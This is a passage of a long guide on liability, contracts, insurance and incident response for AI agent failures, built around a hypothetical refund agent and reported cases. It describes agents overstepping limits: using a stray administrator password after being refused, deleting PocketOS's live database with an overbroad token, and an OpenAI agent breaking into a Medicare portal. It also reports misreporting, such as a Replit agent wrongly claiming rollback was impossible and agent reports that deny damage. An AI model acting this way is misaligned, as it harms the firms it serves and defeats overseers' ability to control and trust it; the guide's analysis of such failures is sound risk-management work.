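In the running example, the agent issued €1.2 million in unjustified refunds. Suppose the retailer also spends €300,000 on investigating the failure, contacting customers and correcting its accounts, for a total loss of €1.5 million. The retailer pays the vendor €240,000 a year.

The cap is only the most the vendor might have to pay. To recover anything, the retailer must show that the vendor broke a promise or a legal duty, and that the contract doesn't exclude the kind of loss the retailer suffered. The table assumes that the retailer has no claim outside the contract and that no exception to the cap applies.

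| Contract terms | Most the retailer can recover | Loss it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| No warranty on the hold; indemnity for copyright claims only | €0 | €1.5 million |
| Warranty on the hold, but all the losses count as indirect | €0 | €1.5 million |
| Warranty on the hold; all losses direct; cap of one year's fees | €240,000 (16%) | €1.26 million |
| Warranty on the hold; all losses direct; cap of five times yearly fees | €1.2 million (80%) | €300,000 |
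| Warranty on the hold; cap of five times yearly fees, but the refunds count as indirect | €300,000 (20%) | €1.2 million |

A direct loss is, roughly, one that naturally follows from the breach, while an indirect loss arises from the customer's particular circumstances. Legal systems draw the line differently. The retailer would argue that unapproved refunds are the natural result of a broken approval hold. The vendor might reply that it sold software, and that the refunds resulted from the retailer's decision to connect that software to its payment system. The parties can avoid this argument by stating in the contract that refunds paid without the required approval, and the reasonable cost of correcting them, are direct losses.

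The cap would have to be 6.25 times the yearly fees to cover the whole €1.5 million. If the agent wrongly paid out €20,000 a day, a cap of one year's fees would cover only the first twelve days, not counting response costs.

New customers may have even less protection, because both developers base their caps only on what the customer has already paid. If the retailer's contract used this formula and the hold failed after three months of monthly payments, the cap would be €60,000, or 4% of the loss. A fixed minimum avoids this problem. For example, the cap could be €240,000 or the last twelve months' fees, whichever is higher.

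### The clauses worth negotiating

A warranty should name the constraint and describe the result it must produce. For the refund agent, it could read: "The platform sends no refund above €100 to the payment system unless an authorised employee has approved it." The retailer could prove a breach from its payment and approval records, without knowing what went wrong inside the platform.

A general promise that the product matches its documentation is weaker, because the vendor usually writes and updates the documentation. Salesforce, for instance, defines documentation as its guides and policies "as updated from time to time". If the retailer must accept this warranty, it should attach the current documentation to the contract.

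Mack notes that vendors argue AI is too unpredictable for rigid warranties. That is a fair objection to promising that a filter will catch every harmful request, but the vendor could still promise that it will catch an agreed share of a fixed set of test cases. The objection doesn't apply to an approval hold written in ordinary code, which should work every time. The vendor can reasonably exclude failures that the retailer caused, for example by raising the threshold or giving the agent a credential that bypasses the platform.

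The remedy matters too. Mack suggests that vendors could offer to retrain the model or give service credits when a product underperforms. A credit for one month's fees would give the retailer €20,000, just over 1% of its loss.

#### A higher cap for named constraints

A vendor has good reasons to resist a high cap. Suppose it has 1,000 customers like the retailer, which together pay €240 million a year. If one faulty update disabled the hold for all of them, a cap of five times the fees would expose the vendor to claims of up to €1.2 billion. The vendor also doesn't control how much money each customer lets the agent handle. But only the vendor can test the update before releasing it, and a very low cap gives it less financial reason to test carefully.

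A reasonable compromise is a separate, higher cap that applies only when a named constraint fails. The vendor could make it conditional on the retailer comparing refunds with approvals every day. This check would usually reveal a failure within a day, so the vendor could agree to a €1.5 million cap without expecting to pay anything near it. The retailer could still claim up to the full amount if something unusual went wrong, such as thousands of refunds in one night.

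Attaching a separate liability rule to one promise has some precedent. According to SAMexpert, Microsoft agreed in June 2026 that its liability for misusing a Copilot Studio agent's web searches will have the same limits as its liability under its customer data commitments. That clause concerns data rather than an agent's actions, but a buyer can ask for the same structure for those actions.

#### Notice of updates

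OpenAI promises to notify customers of an update only if it materially reduces what the service can do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the contract. Such a clause wouldn't have helped the retailer, because a vendor that breaks an approval hold by accident doesn't know it has anything to announce. The retailer needs perhaps two weeks' notice of every planned change to the model, the harness or the approval code, along with a copy of the new version to test.

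Vendors have to fix security holes immediately, and they don't want to maintain old versions for each customer. The contract can therefore allow urgent fixes with same-day notice, and the retailer can run its short set of tests after each fix.

The contract should also cover changes to the vendor's terms. Anthropic can change its commercial terms 30 days after posting the new version, and it emails customers when it does. OpenAI's service terms override its main agreement if the two conflict. A customer that has negotiated a warranty should put it in the signed order, along with a clause saying that the order prevails over anything the vendor publishes later.

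#### Logs, audits and help after a failure

OpenAI will give a customer a copy of its latest independent security audit once a year on request. That report can't show whether the hold stopped a particular refund in March. The retailer needs a record of each approval check for that, and it should be able to export those records and keep them for as long as it might bring a claim.

A vendor may reasonably refuse to let every customer inspect its systems, because inspections take staff time and could expose other customers' data or the product's design. It has less reason to withhold records of the retailer's own agent. The contract could allow a full inspection only after a named constraint has failed, and let an independent expert carry it out in confidence.

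The vendor should also promise to respond within a fixed time, preserve its logs, restore the last working version and explain the cause. The vendor may worry that its explanation will be used against it. The contract can provide that giving facts isn't an admission of liability, but the retailer should refuse any wording that stops it from using those facts in a claim. The parties should agree in advance who pays for the vendor's time, because the retailer will be in a weak position to negotiate while its agent is losing money.

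#### Matching terms with the model developer

A platform vendor can safely promise only what it controls or can obtain from its own suppliers. If the developer gives no notice before changing the model, the vendor can't promise the retailer two weeks' notice. Nor can it promise records that only the developer holds, unless it can get them from the developer. The retailer should therefore ask which rights to notice and records the vendor has against the developer, even if it can't see their contract. For a high-risk agent, the AI Act already requires a written agreement between the provider and its suppliers.

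Matching the caps is harder. Suppose a fault in the model costs ten customers €1.2 million each, and the vendor has promised them all full compensation. The vendor owes €12 million. If it paid the developer €2 million over the last year, a standard cap lets it recover at most that amount. A small vendor might not survive a shortfall of at least €10 million, and a promise from an insolvent company is worth very little to the retailer. The retailer may be better off with a lower cap that the vendor can afford, or has insured, than with a higher one that it can't pay.

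### What a small buyer can expect to get

OpenAI's terms for US federal agencies show that even a very large customer may win only limited concessions from a model developer. In the version the government approved on 30 April 2026, OpenAI dropped the customer's duty to indemnify it and promised refunds if it discontinues a service. The liability cap no longer applies to fraud or to injuries caused by negligence. Some of these changes reflect special rules for federal contracts more than bargaining strength. The government still accepted a general cap of twelve months' payments and an indemnity that covers only intellectual property claims.

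A retailer that spends €240,000 a year is unlikely to get better terms from a developer, but a platform vendor competing for its business may be more flexible. Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022) used TermScout data to compare 880 vendors' standard forms and 117 customers' forms with 289 negotiated agreements. Both sides' forms differed from the negotiated terms. The data predates today's agent platforms, but it suggests that a vendor's standard terms are often an opening offer.

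If the vendor will agree to only a few changes, the retailer should start with the warranty on the hold and the definition of direct losses. Without them, the retailer could recover nothing, even with a cap of five times the fees. It should ask for logs next, since they cost the vendor little and the retailer may need them to prove any claim.

### Terms a court may refuse to enforce

Both developers limit their liability only as far as the law permits, and the law differs between countries. Section 1668 of California's Civil Code invalidates contract terms that exempt a company from responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury. In England, a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and many other limits in standard terms must be reasonable, although some international contracts are exempt from this test.

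German law is stricter. A company can't exclude liability for deliberate harm in advance, and courts review standard terms even between businesses. They often reject clauses that limit liability for gross negligence or leave the customer without a real remedy when the vendor breaches an essential duty. A retailer could argue that holding large refunds is an essential duty on a platform sold for controlled payments. That argument is much stronger against a term the vendor imposed than against one the two companies actually negotiated.

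The vendor's conduct may matter as much as the wording of the clause. A vendor that carelessly released a faulty update but repaired it within a day would probably keep its liability cap in California. If ten customers had already reported the broken hold and the vendor left it unrepaired for two months, the retailer could argue gross negligence or wilful misconduct. OpenAI's agreement itself removes the cap in either case, so the retailer would not need a court to hold the cap unenforceable.

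The contract normally specifies which country's law applies and who decides disputes. Anthropic's terms apply Irish law to customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and send disputes to a single arbitrator in Dublin. For customers elsewhere, California law applies and the arbitrator sits in San Francisco. A German company that accepts such a clause from its platform vendor may lose the protection of German rules on standard terms. It also has to pay for arbitration abroad, which may not be worth it for a claim capped at €240,000.

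### What the contract means for injured outsiders

A liability cap binds only the companies that agreed to it. Suppose the refund agent's permissions fail and it reveals 400 shoppers' addresses and orders to strangers. If the law gives those shoppers a claim against the vendor, they can bring it regardless of the cap in the retailer's contract, which they never signed. The EU's new product liability directive also prevents companies from contracting out of their liability to the people it protects.

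The cap also limits how much of the cost one company can pass to another. If the retailer has to pay each of the 400 shoppers €1,000, it owes €400,000. With a cap of one year's fees, it can recover at most €240,000 from the vendor, even if the vendor's software caused the whole problem. An indemnity for claims by outsiders, with its own higher cap, would close this gap. The indemnity should cover data breaches and wrongful actions by the agent as well as copyright.

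### Which insurance might pay

Insurance can cover part of the losses the contract leaves with the retailer, but the refund loss doesn't fit the usual policies well. Many pay when someone else makes a claim against the policyholder. Here the retailer has lost its own money because software it chose to use made technically authorised payments.

| Policy | What it usually covers | How it might apply to the refund agent |
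|---|---|---|
| Crime | Theft by employees and some fraud by outsiders | Possibly, if fraudsters exploited the broken hold; a mistaken refund is not theft |
| Cyber | Attacks, data breaches and the cost of responding | Possibly part of the €300,000, if the policy covers system failures without an attack |
| Professional or technology liability | Clients' claims about faulty services | The vendor's policy may pay the retailer's claim; the retailer's own policy won't cover its lost refunds |
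| Directors' and officers' liability | Claims against the company's leaders | Possibly, if shareholders sue them for poor oversight |
| General liability | Injury and property damage suffered by others | Probably nothing |

The retailer should check the vendor's insurance as carefully as its own, because the vendor's policy may be the only source of money large enough to pay a claim. It should ask for proof that the vendor has technology liability insurance, and find out the policy's total limit for all customers together and whether it excludes AI. A €5 million policy would soon run out if one update harmed dozens of the vendor's customers.

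#### The new AI exclusions

Insurers have begun to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. State of AI's *AI in Client-Facing Contracts*, a guide for companies that sell services, describes two broader exclusions. Hamilton's professional liability exclusion applies to any claim "in any way involving" the use of generative AI. W.R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion removes AI-related claims from directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability policies.

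Such wording could defeat a claim even if the AI was not at fault. In the running example, the approval hold that failed was ordinary code, but an agent running on a language model issued the refunds, so the loss involves generative AI. The retailer would have a better argument for coverage if the exclusion applied only to losses caused by the AI's output. The retailer should therefore read the exact wording at each renewal rather than assume that last year's cover continues.

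State of AI reports that by January 2026 several insurers also required policyholders to give warranties about AI governance at renewal. A warranty is a statement or promise by the policyholder, and if it is untrue, the insurer may be able to refuse a claim. If the retailer declares that an employee approves every refund above €100 and the hold on those refunds fails, the statement becomes false without anybody at the retailer knowing. A more accurate declaration, if true, would be that the retailer has set up such a hold and tests it daily.

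#### Dedicated AI cover

Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI failures. Armilla began offering one through insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. It assesses an AI product at the start, and the policy can pay if the product later performs worse than expected. For example, it might pay if the share of questions a chatbot answered correctly fell from 95% to 85%. A hold that passed every test and then failed after an update fits this approach fairly well. A threshold that the retailer had set wrongly from the start would not, because the product's performance never got worse. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which helped create the quarterly agent reviews described in the previous section, also combines certification with insurance.

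Before buying such a policy, the retailer should check whether it covers the retailer's own losses or only claims by others. It should also check whether the cover continues when the vendor replaces the model, how soon it must report a failure, and which tests and records the insurer expects. The insurer may make such reporting, testing and record-keeping conditions of cover. A retailer that stopped its daily comparison to save staff time could then lose its insurance, in addition to losing early warning of failures.

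Suppose the retailer has a policy that covers the refunds and response costs, with a limit of €1 million and a deductible (the part of a loss the retailer must bear) of €100,000. The retailer recovers €240,000 from the vendor under a cap of one year's fees, which leaves a loss of €1.26 million. After the deductible, €1.16 million remains, and the insurer pays its limit of €1 million. The retailer then bears €260,000 instead of €1.26 million.

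An insurer that has paid can usually take over the policyholder's claim against whoever caused the loss. The vendor's liability cap would also limit what the insurer could recover, so the insurer may charge more if the cap is low. It may also refuse to pay if the retailer gave up its right to sue the vendor without telling the insurer. Before signing the vendor contract or the policy, the retailer should show the insurer the contract, describe a case in which an update disables the hold, and ask the insurer to confirm in writing whether the policy would cover it.

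## Responding to a failure and finding which constraint gave way

When an agent's constraint fails, the firm should stop the agent and revoke its credentials, preserve the records, notify everyone it must, repair the harm, and then work out which constraint failed. Finding the cause comes last because it can take weeks, and in that time the retailer's refund agent may be losing €20,000 a day while logs expire and legal deadlines pass. People tend to start with the cause anyway because they want to know whose fault the failure was.

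### Stopping the agent and saving the records

The retailer should first block the refund agent in its own payment system, then revoke every other credential the agent holds, and finally pause it on the platform. Revoking a single credential may not be enough, because an agent that is refused access may look for another way to get it. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave agents limited database permissions and left an administrator's password in a table. The agents used the password in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused a request. Qwen3.5-9B used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which the model saw it. The models tested were small, but the PocketOS agent, which ran on a much stronger model, also used a credential meant for something else.

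Pausing the agent is safer than deleting it, because deletion may remove its settings, memory and session history. Somebody should write down what a token gave access to before revoking it, because this can be hard to find out afterwards.

The retailer needs a record of the system's state as well as a list of wrong payments. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reconstructing an event from reconstructing the state of the system that produced it. For the refund agent, the event is a €200 payment without approval. The state includes the threshold in force, the version of the approval code, the model that answered and the credential the agent used. The table applies the paper's seven kinds of record to the refund agent.

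| Record | What it can show | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and settings | Whether the €100 hold was switched on | Retailer and vendor |
| Inputs, retrieved documents and memory | What information the model had | Vendor; retailer in part |
| Model version and configuration | Whether something changed before the failure | Vendor and model developer |
| Tool calls and credentials | What the agent did, and with whose authority | Vendor and the owner of each connected system |
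| Human approvals and overrides | Whether a person agreed to the refund | Vendor and retailer |
| Outputs and completed actions | Which payments went out | Retailer's payment system |
| Losses and response | What the failure cost | Retailer |

On the first day, the retailer should ask the vendor in writing to stop any automatic deletion of these records and to pass the request on to the model developer. Customers normally can't see the developer's internal safety filters or the infrastructure that runs the model, so they need a contractual right to have records from those systems preserved and produced. Leung and colleagues point out that an investigator rarely has to replay the model exactly. A record of the model version, settings, instructions, tool calls and outputs is usually enough. If the dispute is about how the model itself behaved, the developer may have to preserve that version.

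The vendor will want to repair its platform immediately, but it should first save a copy of the faulty code, which the repair could overwrite. Under a related rule in Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system involved in a serious incident must inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

Many of these records contain customers' personal data, which the retailer can't lawfully keep forever just in case it's needed. Leung and colleagues suggest keeping only the data needed to reconstruct a failure, for as long as somebody could still bring a claim, and replacing names with codes and storing the key separately.

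### Who must notify whom, and by when

Several European deadlines can apply to the same failure, and different companies must meet them. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the controller is the company that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on its behalf. With the refund agent, the retailer is normally the controller of its shoppers' data, and the vendor is a processor.

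| Rule | Who notifies whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Controller tells the data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Processor tells the controller | Without undue delay after becoming aware |
| GDPR, Article 34 | Controller tells the people affected | Without undue delay, if the risk to them is high |
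| DORA, Article 19 | Financial firm tells its supervisor about a major ICT incident | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it; a second report within 72 hours of the first, and a final one within a month of the second |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system tells the national authority about a serious incident | As soon as a causal link is reasonably likely, and within 15 days of becoming aware; 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
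| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system tells the provider, then the authority | Immediately after identifying a serious incident |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a model with systemic risk tells the AI Office | Without undue delay |

The 6,000 wrong refunds would probably trigger none of these. They exposed no personal data, the retailer is not a financial firm, and the agent is unlikely to be high-risk. The retailer may still have to notify its insurer and the vendor quickly to keep its claims. If the agent had instead revealed 400 shoppers' addresses to strangers, the retailer would have 72 hours to tell the data protection authority. It would have to report on time even if it did not yet know the cause, but it could add missing information later.

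European data protection authorities generally treat a controller as aware of a breach once its processor has informed it. If the vendor discovers the leak and says nothing for three weeks, the retailer's 72 hours to notify the authority may not have started, though the vendor has probably breached its own duty to tell the retailer without undue delay. A firm should therefore set a fixed number of hours for the vendor's notice in the contract instead of relying on "undue delay". In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the 72 hours to 96 and requiring notice to the authority only for high-risk breaches, so firms should check the current text.

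Losing personal data can be a breach too, even if no outsider sees it, so a European company whose agent deleted its customers' bookings might have to report the deletion. Under DORA, the supervisor expects a report only if the incident counts as major, and the failure of a hold on small refunds may not qualify. The AI Act's two duties for high-risk systems will matter for most business agents only from December 2027.

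American officials have also begun to demand prompt reports. In October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents with their models and fix any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). A few weeks earlier, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson had suggested that the agency's authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers, Brinsa reports.

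### The Medicare breach and the cost of waiting

OpenAI took 83 days to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had broken into a government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline, based largely on emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

| Date in 2026, Australian time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent breaks into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
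| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident after a retrospective review of agent runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's security team finds the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security bodies learn of the incident |

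The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It turned to the Medicare portal after failing to get non-public data from another government body. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or credentials. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no sign so far that it had accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

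The delay still mattered. The flaw remained in September, so for almost three months anyone else who found it could have used it. The agency also lost time to check whether anyone had. If it had kept its access logs for only 60 days, for example, it would have had no record of the June visit by the time OpenAI wrote. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised, and that Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure.

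A 72-hour rule would have shortened only part of the delay. Counting from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to write by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. But the longest gap, almost eight weeks, came before the security team had documented the breach, and a deadline that starts when the company becomes aware of a breach can't shorten that gap. A company that monitors its agents poorly therefore gets more time to report. The daily comparison of refunds with approvals is valuable for the same reason, since it lets the retailer learn of a failure sooner.

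OpenAI also sent its email to a public tip address, where it went unnoticed for about a day and a half. A vendor and its customer should exchange emergency contacts before a failure and confirm by phone that a warning has arrived.

### Repairing the harm at PocketOS

The firm should begin repairs before it knows who was at fault. The retailer can cancel refunds that the bank hasn't yet processed, ask for wrong payments back, and pay any valid claims it held up when it stopped the agent. If the agent destroyed data, the repair depends on whether a copy survived somewhere the agent couldn't reach. Kaya and colleagues describe three recent cases in which an agent deleted a company's live database but such a copy survived. In one, at DataTalks.Club in February 2026, the agent also deleted the automated snapshots, and the company got its data back a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's support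 staff held internally.

The best documented of the three is the deletion at PocketOS, a car rental software company, on 24 April 2026. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder, Crane, writes that the Cursor agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, tried to fix a credential mismatch in the staging environment by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The agent used a token that PocketOS had created to add and remove web domains, but the token gave access to the whole account. A single command sent through Railway's API deleted the volume, which held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway required no confirmation.

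Crane alerted Railway publicly on X within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. On Saturday morning, customers were arriving at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping his clients rebuild the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

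Railway recovered the data on Sunday. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the backups 30 minutes after he connected with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Crane confirmed this, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

So a usable copy had existed all along, and most of the two days' disruption seems to have come from not reaching someone who could retrieve it. Crane's accounts are hard to reconcile. His first statement quotes a reply from Cooper to the original alert, but he later said Cooper acted "the moment he found out". Either way, a public post was a poor substitute for an emergency contact. A firm in this position should ask its provider about every copy the provider has, including those customers can't see, before rebuilding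 anything by hand.

The firm can also prepare for a failure with less effort than PocketOS needed to recover. When Kaya and colleagues ran scripted mistakes on four common databases, the minimum backup setup described in each vendor's documentation restored all the protected records.

### What the four companies said afterwards

Railway now gives customers 48 hours to undo deleting a volume, whether they do it through the website or the API. Previously, API deletions took effect at once and only website deletions had the delay, Abdelwahab explains for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway also keeps offsite backups for disasters. The agent's call had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable on the website, which may explain why Crane believed they were gone. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make clear how much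 access each one gave.

Cooper was less apologetic. He told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token had called an old part of the API that lacked the delay. Railway accepted that its design had faults, but treated the agent and the token as its customer's. Neither Railway's post nor Cooper's statement mentions compensation.

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and contacted lawyers before the data came back. He left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for later. After the recovery, he told ABC News that he had thought PocketOS was protected and would keep using AI every day. Tom's Hardware found no public statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

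### Testing each layer

To find out which constraint failed, an investigator can ask of each one whether it existed, whether it was switched on, whether it worked as documented, and who could have prevented the loss at the least expense. The table lists answers to the first three questions for PocketOS, as far as the public statements allow.

| Constraint | Did it exist, and was it on? | Did it work as described? | Who controlled it |
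|---|---|---|---|
| The model's training | Anthropic trains Claude to pause in ambiguous situations | Not this time | Anthropic |
| Written safety rules | Yes, according to Crane, from both Cursor and PocketOS | The model didn't follow them, and no software enforced them | Cursor and PocketOS |
| Cursor's guardrail against destructive commands | Advertised, according to Crane; unclear whether it was on | It didn't stop the deletion | Cursor, and PocketOS if it was optional |
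| Limits on the token | Disputed; PocketOS's token had none | The token gave full access, as designed | Railway and PocketOS |
| Delay before deletion | On the website but not in the API | Yes, where it existed | Railway |
| Offsite backups | Yes | Yes, after two days | Railway |

Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including one for a single project that the customer could restrict to one environment. But these limits control only where a token works. Apart from a system for outside apps, he describes no token that would let its holder change a domain but not delete a database. If PocketOS needed to manage domains for its live service, even the narrower token might have allowed the deletion.

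PocketOS could easily have prevented the loss by keeping the token out of files the agent could read. Crane says he would never have stored it there if he had known what it could do. That is a fair explanation for misjudging the danger, but a weaker excuse for storing the token there, since any live token is a risk in a file an agent can open. The company could also have kept its own recent backup with another provider.

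The 48-hour delay was the easiest measure for Railway to adopt. Railway had already built one for its website, and it extended it to the API within days of the incident. The change had a drawback, because customers' automated scripts relied on the API acting at once, but it protected every customer, including those who had misunderstood their tokens. Railway was therefore best placed to make the deletion reversible, and PocketOS was best placed to keep this particular agent away from the token. Cursor could have required approval for commands like this one, though a filter may not recognise every destructive command. Anthropic could make such behaviour rarer through training, but it couldn't know which volume held PocketOS's customers' bookings.

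Leung and colleagues reach a similar result using a scale from 0 to 3. They give PocketOS's control boundary a 0 because the agent had instructions about what to avoid, but no technical limit stopped it. They count only software-enforced limits as full evidence of a boundary and treat human review as partial evidence. They also mark the case down because the backups disappeared with the data. Railway's account of its offsite copies undermines that criticism, but the score would stay at 0 because nothing prevented the deletion.

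The answers to the same questions are different for the refund agent. Its approval hold was on, but it stopped working as documented after the vendor's update. Either company could have easily caught the fault with a test refund. Identifying the easiest way to prevent the failure doesn't settle who is legally liable, but it can help the parties decide what to change first.

### Where explanations go wrong

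After the deletion, Crane asked the agent for its reasons, and it produced what he calls a written confession. The reply included statements that the agent had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had broken every principle it was given. Crane presents this as proof, but the model generated the text after the event, in reply to a question, and the text may not describe what led to the deletion. Parts of it can be checked against the command and Railway's records, but not the statement about what the agent "guessed".

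Even the agent's account of the rules is doubtful. The one system rule it quotes at length forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands", but git is a tool for managing versions of code, and deleting a cloud volume isn't a git command. A broader rule against guessing may well have applied. An investigator should still read the actual instructions rather than the agent's summary of them.

An agent's account can also make the damage worse. In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted the live database of an application that the founder of SaaStr was building, then told him that a rollback was impossible, although the platform's rollback worked. Had he believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data. In the experiments by Kaya and colleagues, agents left no usable account in at least 20% of the trials in which they caused damage, mostly because they ran out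 of turns before reporting. Of the reports they did write, at least 4% missed or denied the damaging change.

The opposite mistake is to believe a company's claim that its agent acted alone. According to Brinsa, Ferguson said in September that when AI companies had claimed a system slipped out of human control, the audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told. The PocketOS case doesn't fit that description well, because Crane says nobody asked for a deletion. But the agent never exceeded the access it had been given. Only records of the instructions and permissions can show whether an agent followed instructions or acted without them but within its access.

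Some of those records, including Cursor's logs, are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether Cursor's guardrail was off, failed to recognise the command or never covered it. Each possibility suggests a different party was at fault. If PocketOS had switched the guardrail off, it would be largely at fault. If the guardrail was on and missed a plain deletion command, Crane's complaint about Cursor's marketing would be much stronger.

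People also look for a single culprit. TechCentral.ie quotes a popular reply to Crane's post, "100% this guy's fault", and adds that this was "not entirely wrong". In his statement, Crane details the failings of two vendors and says much less about his own company's choices. Cooper emphasises the customer's agent in his. All three point to something the loss depended on, but a token with narrower permissions or a delay before deletion could have prevented it without any change to the model.

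In Kaya and colleagues' tests with default settings, 0 to 15% of trials ended in permanent loss depending on the database, and 3.0% to 16.8% depending on the model. Some of the difference between databases came from how the researchers set up the tests, so the figures can't be used to rank the databases. But the results suggest that investigating only the model, or only the database, is likely to miss something important.

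Early reports need particular care. Crane wrote his statement before Railway had recovered anything, and in June Leung and colleagues still described the backups as lost. ABC News called Cursor a Railway product, treating two of the four companies as one. An investigator should record the date of each claim and check whether its author later changed it.

### When several vendors' agents act together

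PocketOS was a fairly simple case, with one agent and one destructive command. Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, considers systems in which a coordinating agent divides a task and passes the parts to agents from other companies. If the coordinator chooses those agents while it works, no person has selected the combination, and the deploying firm may not know which agents acted for it.

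Suppose the retailer's refund agent asks another company's agent to check for fraud, and that agent asks a courier's agent about the parcel. The courier's agent replies that it can't find the tracking number. The fraud agent passes this on as "not delivered", and the refund agent pays. The retailer's payment record shows only a refund for a missing parcel. To find the mistake, somebody needs the message each agent received and the one it sent.

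Srinivasan argues that such exchanges are typically unlogged and hard to reconstruct. An injured person would then struggle to prove which company's agent caused the harm, and a court would have no evidence for dividing the fault. She proposes that regulators require a log entry at every handoff, recording which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity that connects it to its developer, since a log is of little use if nobody can tell whose agent it refers to. Her third proposal is for lawmakers to specify how to divide liability among the developers.

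Much of the technology is already under development. The US standards body NIST is working on identity for agents, and the OpenTelemetry project has published common formats for recording their actions and tool calls. Srinivasan thinks a legal duty to use this technology is still missing.

She gives no figures on how often handoffs go unlogged, but her worry fits what is known about single agents, many of which offer customers little monitoring. Logging every handoff would spread shoppers' personal data across more companies, and smaller developers might find it expensive. The logs could instead hold a short reference to each message, with the sending company storing the message itself, but then one company's deletion policy could leave a gap in the record.

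Better tracing would also leave some disputes unresolved. At PocketOS, nobody seriously disputes which agent sent the command or which token it used, but the companies still disagree about who should have prevented the loss. With three vendors' agents, the parties might not be able to establish even those facts. Until the law requires such records, a deploying firm can restrict its agent to approved outside agents and keep its own copy of every message its agent sends or receives. The retailer would then at least have the fraud agent's "not delivered" message and know which company to ask about it.

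## Compensation under the EU's new product liability rules

Someone harmed by an AI agent may never learn which constraint failed or whether any company was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes compensation easier to obtain in such cases. It counts software as a product and imposes strict liability for defective products, which requires no proof of carelessness. The injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but courts can presume some of this.

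The directive lets people, but not companies, claim compensation, and only for injuries, damaged property and lost private data. A person whose agent deletes the family photos could therefore claim, but the retailer that lost €1.2 million through its refund agent could not.

### Where and when the rules apply

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (9 December in the original text, before a correction in May 2026). Older products remain under the 1985 directive that it replaces, but the recitals, the explanatory text before the articles, treat a substantially modified product as new from the day of the modification. An agent on sale since 2025 could therefore come under the new rules after a major update in 2027. The directive doesn't specify when a cloud platform that changes every week first reached the market, so companies and injured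 people are likely to dispute the date.

Member states must turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and some will be late. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by August, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve more had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany passed its law on 8 October, but Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) reports that a Swedish parliamentary committee backed a law that would take effect on 1 January 2027.

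Late transposition matters because a person generally can't rely on a directive alone when suing a private company. Courts must read existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't override the national law's clear wording. The injured person may then be left with a claim against the state for transposing the directive late.

### Whether the agent is a defective product

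The directive treats software as a product whether it runs on a laptop or in the cloud, so both an agent and the platform it runs on qualify. A chatbot's wrong answer is a difficult case because the answer is information, which is not a product, but software generated it. There is little such difficulty when an agent deletes a file, because the harm comes from an action.

The new rules exempt free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. But a company that builds an exempt model into an agent it sells is liable for the model's defects, even though the model's developers are not.

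A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test is about safety rather than usefulness, so an agent isn't defective merely because it sorts holiday photos badly, but it may be if it permanently deletes them without asking. The court considers how the company presented the product, how people could foreseeably use or misuse it, whether it can keep learning, and how other connected products might affect it. An unsafe agent is still defective if the company warns users that "agents may delete files".

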